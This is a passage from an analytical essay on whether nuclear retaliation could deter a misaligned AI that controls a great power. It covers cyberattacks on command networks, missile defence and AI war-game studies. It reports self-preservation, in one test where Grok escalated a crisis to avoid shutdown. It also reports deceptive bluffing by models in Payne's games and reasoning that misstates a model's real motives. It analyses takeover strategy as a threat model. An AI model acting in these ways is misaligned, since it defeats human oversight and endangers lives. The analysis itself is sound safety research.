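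Keeping a command network off the internet protects it less than it seems to. Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, although the plant's computers had no internet connection. Somebody eventually has to bring in an update, a spare part or a maintenance computer, and any of these can carry malicious code. But even an AI that can find a software flaw in an hour needs a copy of the software first, and it may still have to wait years for an opportunity to get its code inside.

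Old equipment offers some protection against hacking. Parts that contain no software can't be hacked, and unusual military software is hard for an outsider to obtain. But decades-old code might contain many flaws that nobody has looked for, which an AI could exploit if it obtained the code, and the owners might struggle to fix them. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024) warns that moving from old equipment to digital technology will make the American system more capable but also open more routes for cyberattack.

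The attacker's main difficulty is knowing whether its program will work when it is used, because it cannot test the attack on the real network. It has to maintain its access for months or years, and the longer it does so, the more chances the defender has to notice. A routine update could also remove the flaw the program relies on, even if the defender doesn't know about the attacker. Defenders can use AI to search their own code for flaws too, and they have the advantage of possessing all of it.

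How long an attacker must block orders depends on the weapon. Half an hour might be enough to catch missiles in their silos. A submarine can wait for weeks, so the attacker would have to keep every channel to it closed, or find and sink it before any channel recovered. A cyberattack is therefore better suited to supporting a physical strike than to replacing one. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that cyber weapons would tempt a state into a nuclear first strike, though a state that had already decided to attack might also use them in the hope of reducing the damage from retaliation.

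A captured state could also use its access for blackmail. It might switch off one important system, then claim that it could switch off all the others. Outside leaders could not quickly tell whether it was bluffing. But the demonstration would show them where to look, and they might respond by putting their remaining forces on higher alert or authorizing officers to fire without further orders.

### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

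Some states have arranged for their nuclear forces to be able to retaliate even if an attack kills the government. Each new British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commander of every missile submarine, who opens it only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, but only the prime minister knows what the current letters say. Killing the prime minister would therefore not prevent a submarine from firing.

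Prime ministers have reportedly also considered telling the commander to place the submarine under American command. This would be disastrous if the AI controlled the United States, and a British government that knew about the AI would have to rewrite the letters. The commander would also have to use whatever signals the submarine could receive at sea to judge whether Britain still existed. A captured state might try to fake these signals, but it would have to keep doing so for the rest of the patrol.

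The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", and Russia is widely thought to have kept a version of it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked:

1. Someone had to switch the system on, after which it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
2. If the sensors indicated a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership was still active.
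3. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to trigger retaliation automatically, while Schwartz and Horowitz call it semi-autonomous because an officer still made the final decision. An attacker could hope that the officer would refuse, but its survival would then depend on someone it had probably never identified.

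Perimeter also makes a cyberattack on Russia's command links riskier for the attacker. Cutting the link to Moscow would normally delay a Russian response. With Perimeter switched on, the same cut combined with a nuclear explosion would pass the launch decision to an officer who had good reason to believe that the country's leaders were dead. The more thoroughly an attacker silenced the leadership, the more likely it would be to trigger Perimeter. However, Perimeter's own sensors and links could also fail or come under attack.

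States with strict central control are more exposed to decapitation. If crews cannot arm their weapons without a code from the capital, killing or isolating the leaders may be enough to prevent retaliation. Looser control removes that weakness but makes an unauthorised launch, whether by thieves or a mad commander, more likely.

### AI inside the outside states' own systems

Outside states will want AI to defend these networks, because human programmers could not find and fix flaws as quickly as a captured state's AI could find them. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has made some progress in using AI to protect nuclear command from cyberattack, though nuclear uses have had lower priority than intelligence analysis, planning and office work. It also notes that China and the United States publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans must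 keep control of nuclear weapons.

That commitment does not cover the information used to make the decision, which an AI could distort without any authority to launch. An AI that defends the network is in an especially sensitive position because it needs access to almost all of it.

Governments using these tools would urgently need to know where they came from. If the captured state were the United States, allied governments might be running American models on American cloud services. The AI could have hidden instructions in those models before anyone realised it was in control. Software that a government had trained itself would be safer, but the captured state could still feed it misleading data, much as launcher crews could try to fool the captured state's image-recognition programs.

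Requiring both satellites and radar to confirm an attack partly protects against false alarms, because one fault is unlikely to affect two systems that rely on different physics. Suppose a real attack is under way on one day in 10,000, and a warning system that never misses an attack raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When that system raises an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about 9 per cent. If a second system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance rises to about 99 per cent.

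But if the same AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, an error in that model can produce both alarms, and the second is much weaker confirmation than it appears. An outside state could avoid this by having separate teams build different software for each sensor, and by keeping at least one path from sensor to leader free of AI. That path would be slower, and the government would have to decide before a crisis whether it was willing to wait for it.

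## Stopping the surviving warheads with missile defence

However well a first strike went, the attacker would have to expect some weapons to survive and some crews to fire them. Missile defence would be its last protection. Most studies assess whether a defence could stop a deliberate attack by an undamaged force, but a captured state that struck first would only have to stop the surviving warheads.

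### Fifty warheads instead of a thousand

Suppose an outside state has 1,000 warheads ready to fire. If a first strike destroys 95 per cent of them, 50 remain. If the captured state's defences then stop 90 per cent of those, five get through. Without the first strike, the same defences would let through 100.

| First strike destroys | Warheads left | Get through a 50% defence | Get through a 90% defence | Get through a 99% defence |
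|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

This is why *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats missile defence as a way to intercept the warheads that survive a first strike. It considers a first strike or a missile shield unlikely to succeed alone, but finds it plausible that the two together would.

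The figures in the table are averages. If a defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of 50 warheads, and each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance that none gets through is only about half a per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 50, the defence would need a 99.98 per cent chance of stopping each one.

Five warheads would deter almost any government from a war it could avoid. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that one warhead exploding over a major American city could kill a million people, so five could kill more Americans than all the country's wars have. An AI that did not value those people would consider what else the warheads could hit. The outside state could not choose which five got through, but if it aimed ten of its 50 warheads at each of five chip plants, each plant would have a 65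 per cent chance of being hit.

China would be much worse off. If only three or four of its deployed warheads survived a surprise attack, a defence with a 90 per cent chance of intercepting each one would stop them all about 70 per cent of the time.

### Three chances to hit a missile

The American Physical Society studied whether the United States could stop a single North Korean missile, or ten fired together, within the next 15 years. It concluded that the country's ability to do so is low and will probably stay low, although the United States has spent more than $400 billion on missile defence since 1957. The study left out Russian and Chinese missiles because they would be harder to stop.

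A missile's boost phase, when its rocket is still burning, lasts three to five minutes. The missile is bright and still carries all its warheads, so one hit can stop them all, but there is very little time. North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, and an interceptor would have to hit it within 145 seconds to protect Boston. Detecting the launch and working out where to aim takes the first 45 seconds. In the remaining 100 seconds, an interceptor with a top speed of 5 km a second travels less than 500 km. The study found no safe position at sea or in the air from which it could arrive in time if North Korea launched from the north-centre of the country. Many Russian and Chinese launch sites are much further inland, so only interceptors in orbit could reach missiles fired from them.

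In the midcourse phase, warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which may give the defender time for more than one shot. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. A state can release many metal-coated balloons that look like warheads. It can also put the real warhead inside a balloon, so that the decoys only have to look like other balloons.

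Laura Grego, who co-chaired the study and is research director for global security at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has analysed how the current American system handles this. Its interceptors release a "kill vehicle" that steers into the target. According to her earlier work, which the study uses, the kill vehicle first detects the warhead and the objects around it as points of light about a minute before impact, and cannot distinguish their shapes until the last few seconds.

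This system has hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Only two of those tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, and any decoys were deliberately made much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. Operators would therefore fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If each had a 55 per cent chance of success and they failed independently, four interceptors would stop 96 per cent of warheads. But a decoy that fooled the first interceptor would probably fool the others too.

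The United States has 44 of these interceptors, enough for about ten objects. Stopping 50 warheads would take 200 interceptors, or 2,000 if each warhead came with nine convincing decoys. The existing 44 might be enough to stop the three or four warheads China had left, but only if they came without good decoys.

The retaliating state could also blind the defence. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, which would disrupt the radars that track warheads. A submarine crew could use its first warhead for this and aim the rest at targets on the ground.

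The terminal phase, when the warhead falls back through the atmosphere, lasts less than a minute. Air strips away light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds. Interceptors must therefore be close to whatever they protect, so one battery can cover a city or a base but not a country. This could suit an AI better than a government, because the AI might defend its data centres and chip plants and leave most cities exposed. Such interceptors would not help against high-altitude explosions meant to damage electronics, which happen far above their reach.

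The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* rejects a common argument for missile defence, that Israel's record shows a national shield would work. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, and by the Society's figures the defenders stopped 60 to 80 per cent of those that did not fail on their own. At that rate, 10 to 20 of 50 nuclear warheads would get through. Iran had also given warning, and its missiles were much slower than intercontinental ones.

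### Where the figure of 1,600 interceptors comes from

According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors are needed to "reliably destroy" one Hwasong-18. The American Physical Society study gives the same figure as a minimum. Its estimate assumes that the interceptors fire automatically, that all of them work and that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and it leaves Alaska and the northernmost American cities undefended. Under those assumptions, 1,600 interceptors guarantee that at least one is close enough to attempt an interception, but not that it hits, so "reliably" is too strong.

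So many interceptors are needed because a satellite in low orbit cannot stay over one place. It circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, so most interceptors are over an ocean or another continent when a missile is launched. A satellite at a height of about 36,000 km can stay over one place, but an interceptor travelling at 4 km a second would take two and a half hours to come down from there.

By a rough calculation, only about one interceptor in 700 would be within reach of a Hwasong-18 at any moment. The study assumes that an interceptor accelerates at ten times the force of gravity to 4 km a second and has 120 seconds to reach the missile. It can travel about 400 km in that time, so it covers a circle of about 500,000 square km. The study has the interceptors orbit between 45 degrees north and 45 degrees south, a band of about 360 million square km, which is about 700 times as large. A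 fleet of 1,600 would therefore have about two interceptors in range on average, and a smaller fleet would leave gaps.

The older Hwasong-15 uses liquid fuel and burns for 289 seconds. This gives an interceptor nearly twice as long to fly and roughly doubles its reach, so a quarter as many interceptors are enough.

| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire automatically | Needed with 30 seconds to decide |
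|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Other estimates are similar. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) cites a calculation by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute that about 1,900 orbiting interceptors would keep an average of two within reach of every point on Earth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that defending against ten missiles launched nearly at once would take about 7,800.

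The number of interceptors needed in orbit grows with how many missiles take off together from one area. Missiles launched more than about 200 seconds apart, or from places far apart, face different interceptors. A first strike would also help the defence, because scattered surviving missiles fired whenever possible would be easier to stop than a planned salvo. But the survivors might all be on one submarine. A Russian Borei-class boat can fire 16 missiles in quick succession from one spot, and at 1,600 interceptors per missile the captured state would need about 25,600 in orbit. The 100,000 that Pimpale imagines could stop about 60 such missiles at once.

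### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is trying to build such a shield. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attack by any country, later named Golden Dome. According to PBS (2026), Trump first put the cost at $175 billion and expected the system to be fully operational before he leaves office in January 2029.

Golden Dome's schedule is now longer. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes two stages that the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, set out in September. The first, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against attacks by smaller states and against surprise strikes on American leaders. The second, due in 2035, will add new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

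Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years, while the CBO estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty. The two figures probably cover different systems, because the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO, which instead costed a system that would meet the requirements of Trump's order. Orbiting interceptors are the largest item. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* prices the 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, or about $172 billion for the first set. They have to fly so low that atmospheric drag limits them to about five years in orbit, so nearly 1,600 would need replacing each year, at a cost of about $35 billion. Even this system would probably fail against an all-out attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026).

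Testing has only begun. In August 2026 Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests of parts for orbiting interceptors, the first of four milestones in a prize competition. Flight tests start in 2027. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that its command software had passed several tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details are scarce.

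Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon asked for most of the 2027 money through a special budget bill that may not pass. Senate appropriators have proposed adding $9.4 billion to the $398 million the Pentagon requested in ordinary funding, and they want an independent cost estimate. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reported in October that leading senators doubted whether the system would work.

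An AI that captured the United States in the next few years would therefore have weak missile defences. Scoles adds that even the CBO's 7,800 interceptors would not be meant to stop a large Russian or Chinese strike. But this limit reassures Russia and China only while their forces are intact, because a first strike could leave them able to launch only a small strike, which the interceptors might stop.

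### What AI could and could not improve

AI could help the defence fire sooner. Giving people 30 seconds to decide more than doubles the number of interceptors needed against a Hwasong-18, and a captured state could avoid that delay by letting the AI fire. The American Physical Society accepts that machine learning might also help sensors work out a missile's path sooner. If interceptors could launch 30 seconds after the missile instead of 45, they would reach about 460 km instead of 400, and about 1,200 might be enough instead of 1,600. But the outside state decides how fast its rockets burn, and a missile that burned out 30 seconds sooner would hurt the defence about as much as a 30-second delay in firing.

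Decoys are a harder problem for AI. Software could combine radar and infrared data to detect that one balloon cools or wobbles differently from the rest. But it would need examples to learn from, and according to the study, a state that hides warheads in balloons could test the balloons indoors, where no one else can see them. The state could also use AI to design balloons that behave more alike.

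Cheaper production might matter more, because analysts quoted in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) identify the interceptors themselves as the main expense. The Society estimates that each extra North Korean missile costs about $20 million and forces the United States to spend about 1,000 times as much on orbiting interceptors. That estimate assumes each tonne of equipment costs $32 million to $54 million to build and launch. SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $3 million a tonne, and at that price the ratio would fall to between 55 and 95 to one. If the two savings do not overlap, the tenfold saving that Pimpale expects from AI would reduce it to between five and ten to one.

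Each missile would still cost less than the defence needed to stop it. But if a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of the outside state's missiles, the state would have to buy 20, for $400 million, to have one left. Stopping that one would cost the captured state $110 million to $190 million. This comparison leaves out the cost of the first strike. The outside state could also protect its missiles better by adding submarines or decoys than by buying more missiles. Even so, a missile defence that would be too expensive on its own could become affordable when combined with a first strike.

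Lasers would ease the time limit because their light reaches the target almost instantly. A three-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile up to 300 km away by staying on it for 5 to 20 seconds, then move on to another. The laser on some American destroyers has a fiftieth of that power, 60 kilowatts, and according to the study, a suitable one is unlikely within 15 years. AI might speed up development, but a laser in low orbit with a range of 300 km would still be too far away from most launches as it circled the Earth.

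AI would not remove the drag on low satellites either. If each satellite lasted five years, a fleet of 100,000 would need 55 replacements a day for as long as the captured state wanted protection. Other governments would see the fleet being launched and could add warheads, or attack it before it was complete. They would have another reason to respond because the interceptors could also destroy satellites, perhaps even those in high orbits that watch for missile launches. A captured state could use the interceptors to blind its opponents at the start of a first strike.

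### Weapons that avoid the shield

Russia and China began preparing for American missile defences long before Golden Dome. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited such defences, and Vladimir Putin has since announced several weapons designed to defeat them. One is the Sarmat, a large missile with room for many warheads and decoys. China has worked on decoys, jamming and manoeuvring warheads, and has built hundreds of new silos. In May 2025 the two governments jointly called Golden Dome deeply destabilising.

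Some of their weapons, and some cruder methods, avoid most missile defences altogether.

| Method | How it avoids missile defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | Flies too low for interceptors that work in space, and can turn | Starts on a rocket that orbiting interceptors could hit |
| Warhead sent partly around the Earth in orbit | Can approach from the south, while American radars mostly face north | Also starts on a rocket |
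| Nuclear-powered cruise missile (Russia's Burevestnik) | Flies through the atmosphere, with a very long range | Air defences could shoot it down if they found it |
| Nuclear-powered torpedo (Russia's Poseidon) | Travels underwater | Can strike only at or near the coast |
| Short-range missile from a ship near the coast | Gives very little warning | The ship has to get close |
| Smuggled bomb | Is already in place | The captured state might find it, or someone might steal it |

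Poseidon is an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, so missile interceptors cannot stop it. At an assumed speed of 100 km an hour, it would take more than three days to travel 8,000 km, which is too slow for a surprise attack but matters little for retaliation. Putin announced successful tests of Poseidon and the Burevestnik cruise missile in October 2025, but a test does not show that either could get past a defender who was looking for it. A submarine has to carry Poseidon to sea, so a first strike could destroy it in port. Poseidon also threatens ports and coastal cities more than inland data centres, so it would deter a president more than it would deter an AI that had moved its computers inland.

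A few such weapons could still limit the benefit of a better shield. If the outside state in the first example also had ten of them and half reached their targets, ten warheads would arrive in all, five through the shield and five around it. Raising the shield's effectiveness from 90 to 99 per cent would reduce the total only to five or six.

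## How AI models respond to nuclear threats in simulated crises

Warheads that survive a first strike restrain an AI only if the threat of retaliation makes it hold back. Nobody can test this on an AI that governs a great power, so researchers have asked language models, the systems behind chatbots, to play the leaders of nuclear states.

In an early game of this kind, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of invented countries. Some models got into arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis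 between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their choices. That game had no nuclear options, so it does not show how models and people differ under a nuclear threat.

### Payne's 21 games

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, a much more detailed experiment. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads.

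On every turn, each model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the crisis, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do (the signal) and separately chose what it would really do (the action).

A model could bluff, because its signal did not have to match its action. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and population centres. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side with a large enough lead won outright. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

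GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, but it usually went further than it had announced once it began making nuclear threats.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic strikes. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing.

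The 95 per cent figure is consistent with the models choosing nuclear strikes in only a small share of their decisions. An average game contained about 31 decisions, counting both players. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or worse in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

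### GPT-5.2 against Gemini

In one game, Payne told the players that their opponent wanted to overthrow their government, and that defeat could mean prison or execution for its leaders. The game had a limit of 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for most of it. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack.

Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing. It predicted that its own nuclear superiority, which it put at 95 per cent, would limit GPT-5.2 to conventional weapons. But GPT-5.2 was losing territory and had almost run out of time. On turn 19 it ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, specifying military targets and ruling out population centres.

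Payne's rules gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the list, to imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions. The attack moved up three steps to become an all-out strike on Gemini's capital and cities, and the game ended.

Gemini's arsenal had failed to deter an opponent that expected to lose anyway. But Gemini also had no turn left to retaliate, because a sufficiently one-sided attack won the game at once. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn. The study is therefore a poor test of second-strike forces.

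The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only make an action more aggressive. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament. Gemini chose the third deliberately, in a scenario where Payne had told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive.

### How often a threat made the opponent back down

| What one side did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated afterwards |
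|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level action, including warnings | 268 | 25% |
| Tactical nuclear strike or worse | 28 | 14% |
| Threat of the form "if you do this, we will do that" | 285 | 27% |

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred and more often provoked escalation. (The main text of the study gives 18 per cent for tactical strikes, against 14 per cent in the appendix. Payne's shorter account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25 per cent, which in the study covers all nuclear-level actions.)

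Payne does not report how often opponents backed down when nobody had made a nuclear threat, so these rates are hard to interpret. A rate of 25 per cent would suggest that threats helped if opponents otherwise backed down on 10 per cent of turns, but that threats made things worse if they otherwise did so on 40 per cent. Payne also counts a conditional threat as a failure if the opponent stayed at the same level, although deterrence often aims only to stop the other side from going further.

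GPT-5.2 made about 85 per cent of the conditional threats and often did not carry them out, so opponents had good reason to ignore them. Claude made 34 threats, which worked only slightly more often, 29 per cent of the time.

Deadlines had a much clearer effect on GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made it reluctant to escalate, but that the certainty of defeat could overcome this reluctance. The games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, the result fits the earlier calculation, in which an AI that expects to lose power soon has less reason to delay an attack.

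### Goals and training texts

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, studied why AI players escalate, using a game in which two nuclear-armed countries had a long-standing border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

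League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' dispositions, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list. If they are right, the result is worrying for this scenario, because a misaligned AI in power would presumably have strong objectives of its own. Stronger objectives would mean a larger *G* in the earlier inequality, which would make the same threat less effective.

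*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter adversaries, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. A model may therefore act more willing to fight than real leaders are.

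Critics mainly object that games between language models provide data about language models, not about people. This objection matters less here because the question is how an AI would behave. But the models in these games are not the AI that would control a great power.

Models look more restrained when researchers ask them for a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios in several versions and asked each question five times. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The models had no opponent to beat over many turns, which may explain much of the difference from Payne's results. For the same reason, the benchmark does not show how a model responds when a rival threatens it.

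The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10 per cent when advising the United States. If a captured state's AI were this erratic, outside leaders could learn little from how it had responded to their last threat. A more capable AI with settled goals might be much more consistent.

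### When the other side cannot retaliate

Removing the threat of retaliation helps show whether a model has other reasons to hold back. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over resources. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and a launch would destroy it and win the game at no risk. Touchent did not mention civilians or ethics and told the models that their leaders expected to win.

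The table shows how often five of the models launched, with 30 runs for each figure.

| Model | When losing | When level | When already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the simulated crises, Claude Opus 4.6 refrained from launching nuclear weapons unless it was losing. Fear of retaliation cannot explain this restraint. The model may have absorbed some human reluctance to kill, or it may have judged a launch unnecessary. A misaligned AI might not have either reason to refrain.

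GPT-5.2 launched every time in one experiment, but it never deliberately chose an all-out attack in Payne's games, where its opponent also had nuclear weapons. The risk of retaliation may have restrained it. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, including their instructions and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A small change to the prompt could remove most of the restraint that did appear. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, telling it to write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. When it was told to write the analysis in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent, although the rest of the prompt was still in English. In the main experiment, the model mentioned moral costs and lost lives far more often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

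### Threats to people and threats to the AI

An informal test of newer models comes closer to measuring what an AI would mind losing. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) told the models that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of their citizens, and that destroying it would kill enemy civilians nearby. Claude and GPT always refused once the strike would kill three enemy civilians for each citizen saved. Grok still struck in 41 per cent of cases when the ratio was thirty to one. All five models gave some weight to protecting their own citizens, which is expected because the scenario presents that as a leader's job.

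Fitoussi also had the models play an AI that manages a minor naval crisis for a government. At first, all five chose to calm the crisis every time. Fitoussi then added that parliament would permanently shut the AI down if it calmed the crisis again. Four models still did so in almost every run, but Grok escalated in 299 out of 300. It kept escalating when Fitoussi raised the resulting risk of war from 10 to 60 per cent.

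A threat to the AI itself had an enormous effect on Grok and almost none on the other models. It pushed Grok towards war because the threatened punishment was for restraint. A test closer to deterrence would instead threaten the AI with shutdown if it escalated.

Another of Fitoussi's results suggests that the reasons models give for their choices can be unreliable. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, but when it played China in the same situation, it never struck the United States. It defended both choices with moral arguments and never gave the enemy's nationality as a reason. The roughly 780,000 words of reasoning that Payne's models produced may also be an unreliable guide to why they acted as they did.

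### A more direct test

The models in Payne's study played human leaders. Payne described one president as cautious and anxious about looking weak, and the rival leader as inclined to take risks. A model that follows such a description may reveal more about its role-playing than about its own goals. It also loses nothing if its imaginary country is destroyed. Touchent explicitly presented the exercise as an academic game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

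Good behaviour in these simulations would also prove little, because a misaligned AI that suspected it was being tested would have a reason to appear peaceful. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that war games can expose failures in AI systems but cannot show that the systems are safe. None of these experiments shows that current models have the goals of a misaligned AI in power, or shows how such an AI would weigh a real nuclear threat.

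A more useful experiment would give the opponent a force that could certainly retaliate, and would run long enough for the attacker to suffer the damage. Researchers could tell some simulated leaders to protect their population and others only to keep a set of data centres running. They could then vary whether retaliation would destroy the cities, the data centres or nothing.

If the second group ignored threats to cities but held back when its data centres were at risk, that would support the argument that threats against a population do not deter an AI indifferent to it. If threats to cities also restrained that group, researchers could check whether this was because the data centres depended on human workers. They would need many runs, because with 30 per condition, as in Touchent's experiment, a fall in the attack rate from 40 to 20 per cent could easily be due to chance.

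Such a test would still show only how a model reasons from values that someone has assigned to it. Researchers could instead train a small model to pursue an unintended goal of its own, then place it in the same crisis without mentioning that goal. If the model held back only when retaliation threatened the goal, that would be better evidence about a misaligned AI than games in which a model plays a president.

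## Whether outside states would carry out the threat

Even an AI that feared retaliation would ignore a threat it did not believe, so deterrence depends heavily on *w*, the chance that outside leaders would fire. Those leaders would have strong reasons not to, because most of the people they killed would not have chosen to live under the AI's control, and the captured state could fire back with its own nuclear weapons.

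### When firing would make sense

Suppose a leader has to decide whether to strike the captured state. Let *A* be what the leader's country will lose if it does nothing, and *e* the share of that loss a strike would prevent. Let *r* be the chance that the strike provokes a nuclear reply that would not otherwise have come, and *K* the damage from that reply. Leaving morality and anger aside, the leader should strike if

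*e* × *A* > *r* × *K*

The figures in the table are invented, on a scale where 100 is everything the leader wants to protect.

| Situation | *A* | *e* | *r* | *K* | Loss prevented | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes a small demand | 3 | 50% | 90% | 90 | 1.5 | 81 |
| The AI is about to gain permanent control of the country | 100 | 50% | 90% | 90 | 50 | 81 |
| The AI has destroyed most of the country and is still attacking | 20 | 50% | 20% | 18 | 10 | 3.6 |

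Nobody would start a nuclear war over the small demand. More surprisingly, even a leader who expected to lose everything should hold fire, because the strike would only half work and would almost certainly bring retaliation. This leader should strike only if *r* fell below about 56 per cent or *e* rose above 81 per cent.

Retaliation is most believable after an all-out nuclear attack, when the attacked state has little left to lose. Anger, duty and orders written in advance, such as the British letters of last resort, would all make retaliation more likely. It would also have a practical purpose, since it could destroy computers and factories that the AI needed for its next attack.

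A more selective nuclear attack would be harder to retaliate against. If the AI destroyed a country's missile silos but spared its cities, the country's leader would still have nearly everything to lose by retaliating. The AI could also attack one nuclear state at a time. Schwartz and Horowitz recall that Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. China would face a similar choice if a captured United States attacked only Russia, though it would know that it might be next.

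The war in Ukraine offers some evidence about slower expansion. Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert in February 2022, and NATO countries then sent Ukraine increasingly sophisticated weapons but no troops. Weiner, in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, counts this as a failure of deterrence, although the threat may have helped keep troops out. No single delivery was worth a nuclear war to Russia. Yet according to Schwartz and Horowitz, US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 per cent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. The threat was apparently much more believable as a response to sudden defeat than to one more shipment of missiles. An AI expanding slowly would therefore want to avoid causing anything that looked like a collapse.

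### The moral objection

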